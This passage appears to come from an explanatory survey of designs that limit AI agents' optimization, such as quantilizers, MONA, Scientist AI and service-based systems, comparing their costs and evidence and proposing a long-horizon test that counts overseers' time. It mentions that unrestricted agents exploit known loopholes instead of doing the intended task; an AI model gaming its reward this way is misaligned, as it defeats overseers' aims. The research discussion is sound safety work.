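| Quantilizer | Extra computing to generate many candidates; some loss if the score is accurate | Needs a trusted source of whole plans; can't take steps that source never would | Three small games, and related tests on language models |
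| MONA | None if the task is a single step, but no protection either | Loses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise | Two two-step tasks for language models and a small grid |
| Scientist AI | Probably little for forecasts and explanations | Needs a scaffold to act, plus a risk check on each action | Argument only |
| Services | Little, since the task already has limits | People have to divide up the work and connect the results | Argument, and the mixed record of the market |

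Researchers have measured how much performance these limits sacrifice mainly on tasks with a known loophole. This favours the limits, because the unrestricted agent exploits the loophole instead of doing the intended task. The loan experiment comes closest to measuring a real loss, because using nationality did improve the decisions. If a task's reward were accurate, an agent trained with MONA could at best match one trained to plan ahead.

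None of the experiments covers work that takes weeks, where the losses are likely to be largest. A fair test could give otherwise identical agents a long research project, limit some of them, and have experts judge the results without knowing which agents were limited. It would also have to count the overseers' time. If approving a step takes a person one minute, training an agent on 1,000 projects of 500 steps each would take over 8,000 hours of people's time, unless a trained model did most of the approving. Heath's results suggest that such a model could become the main source of lost performance.
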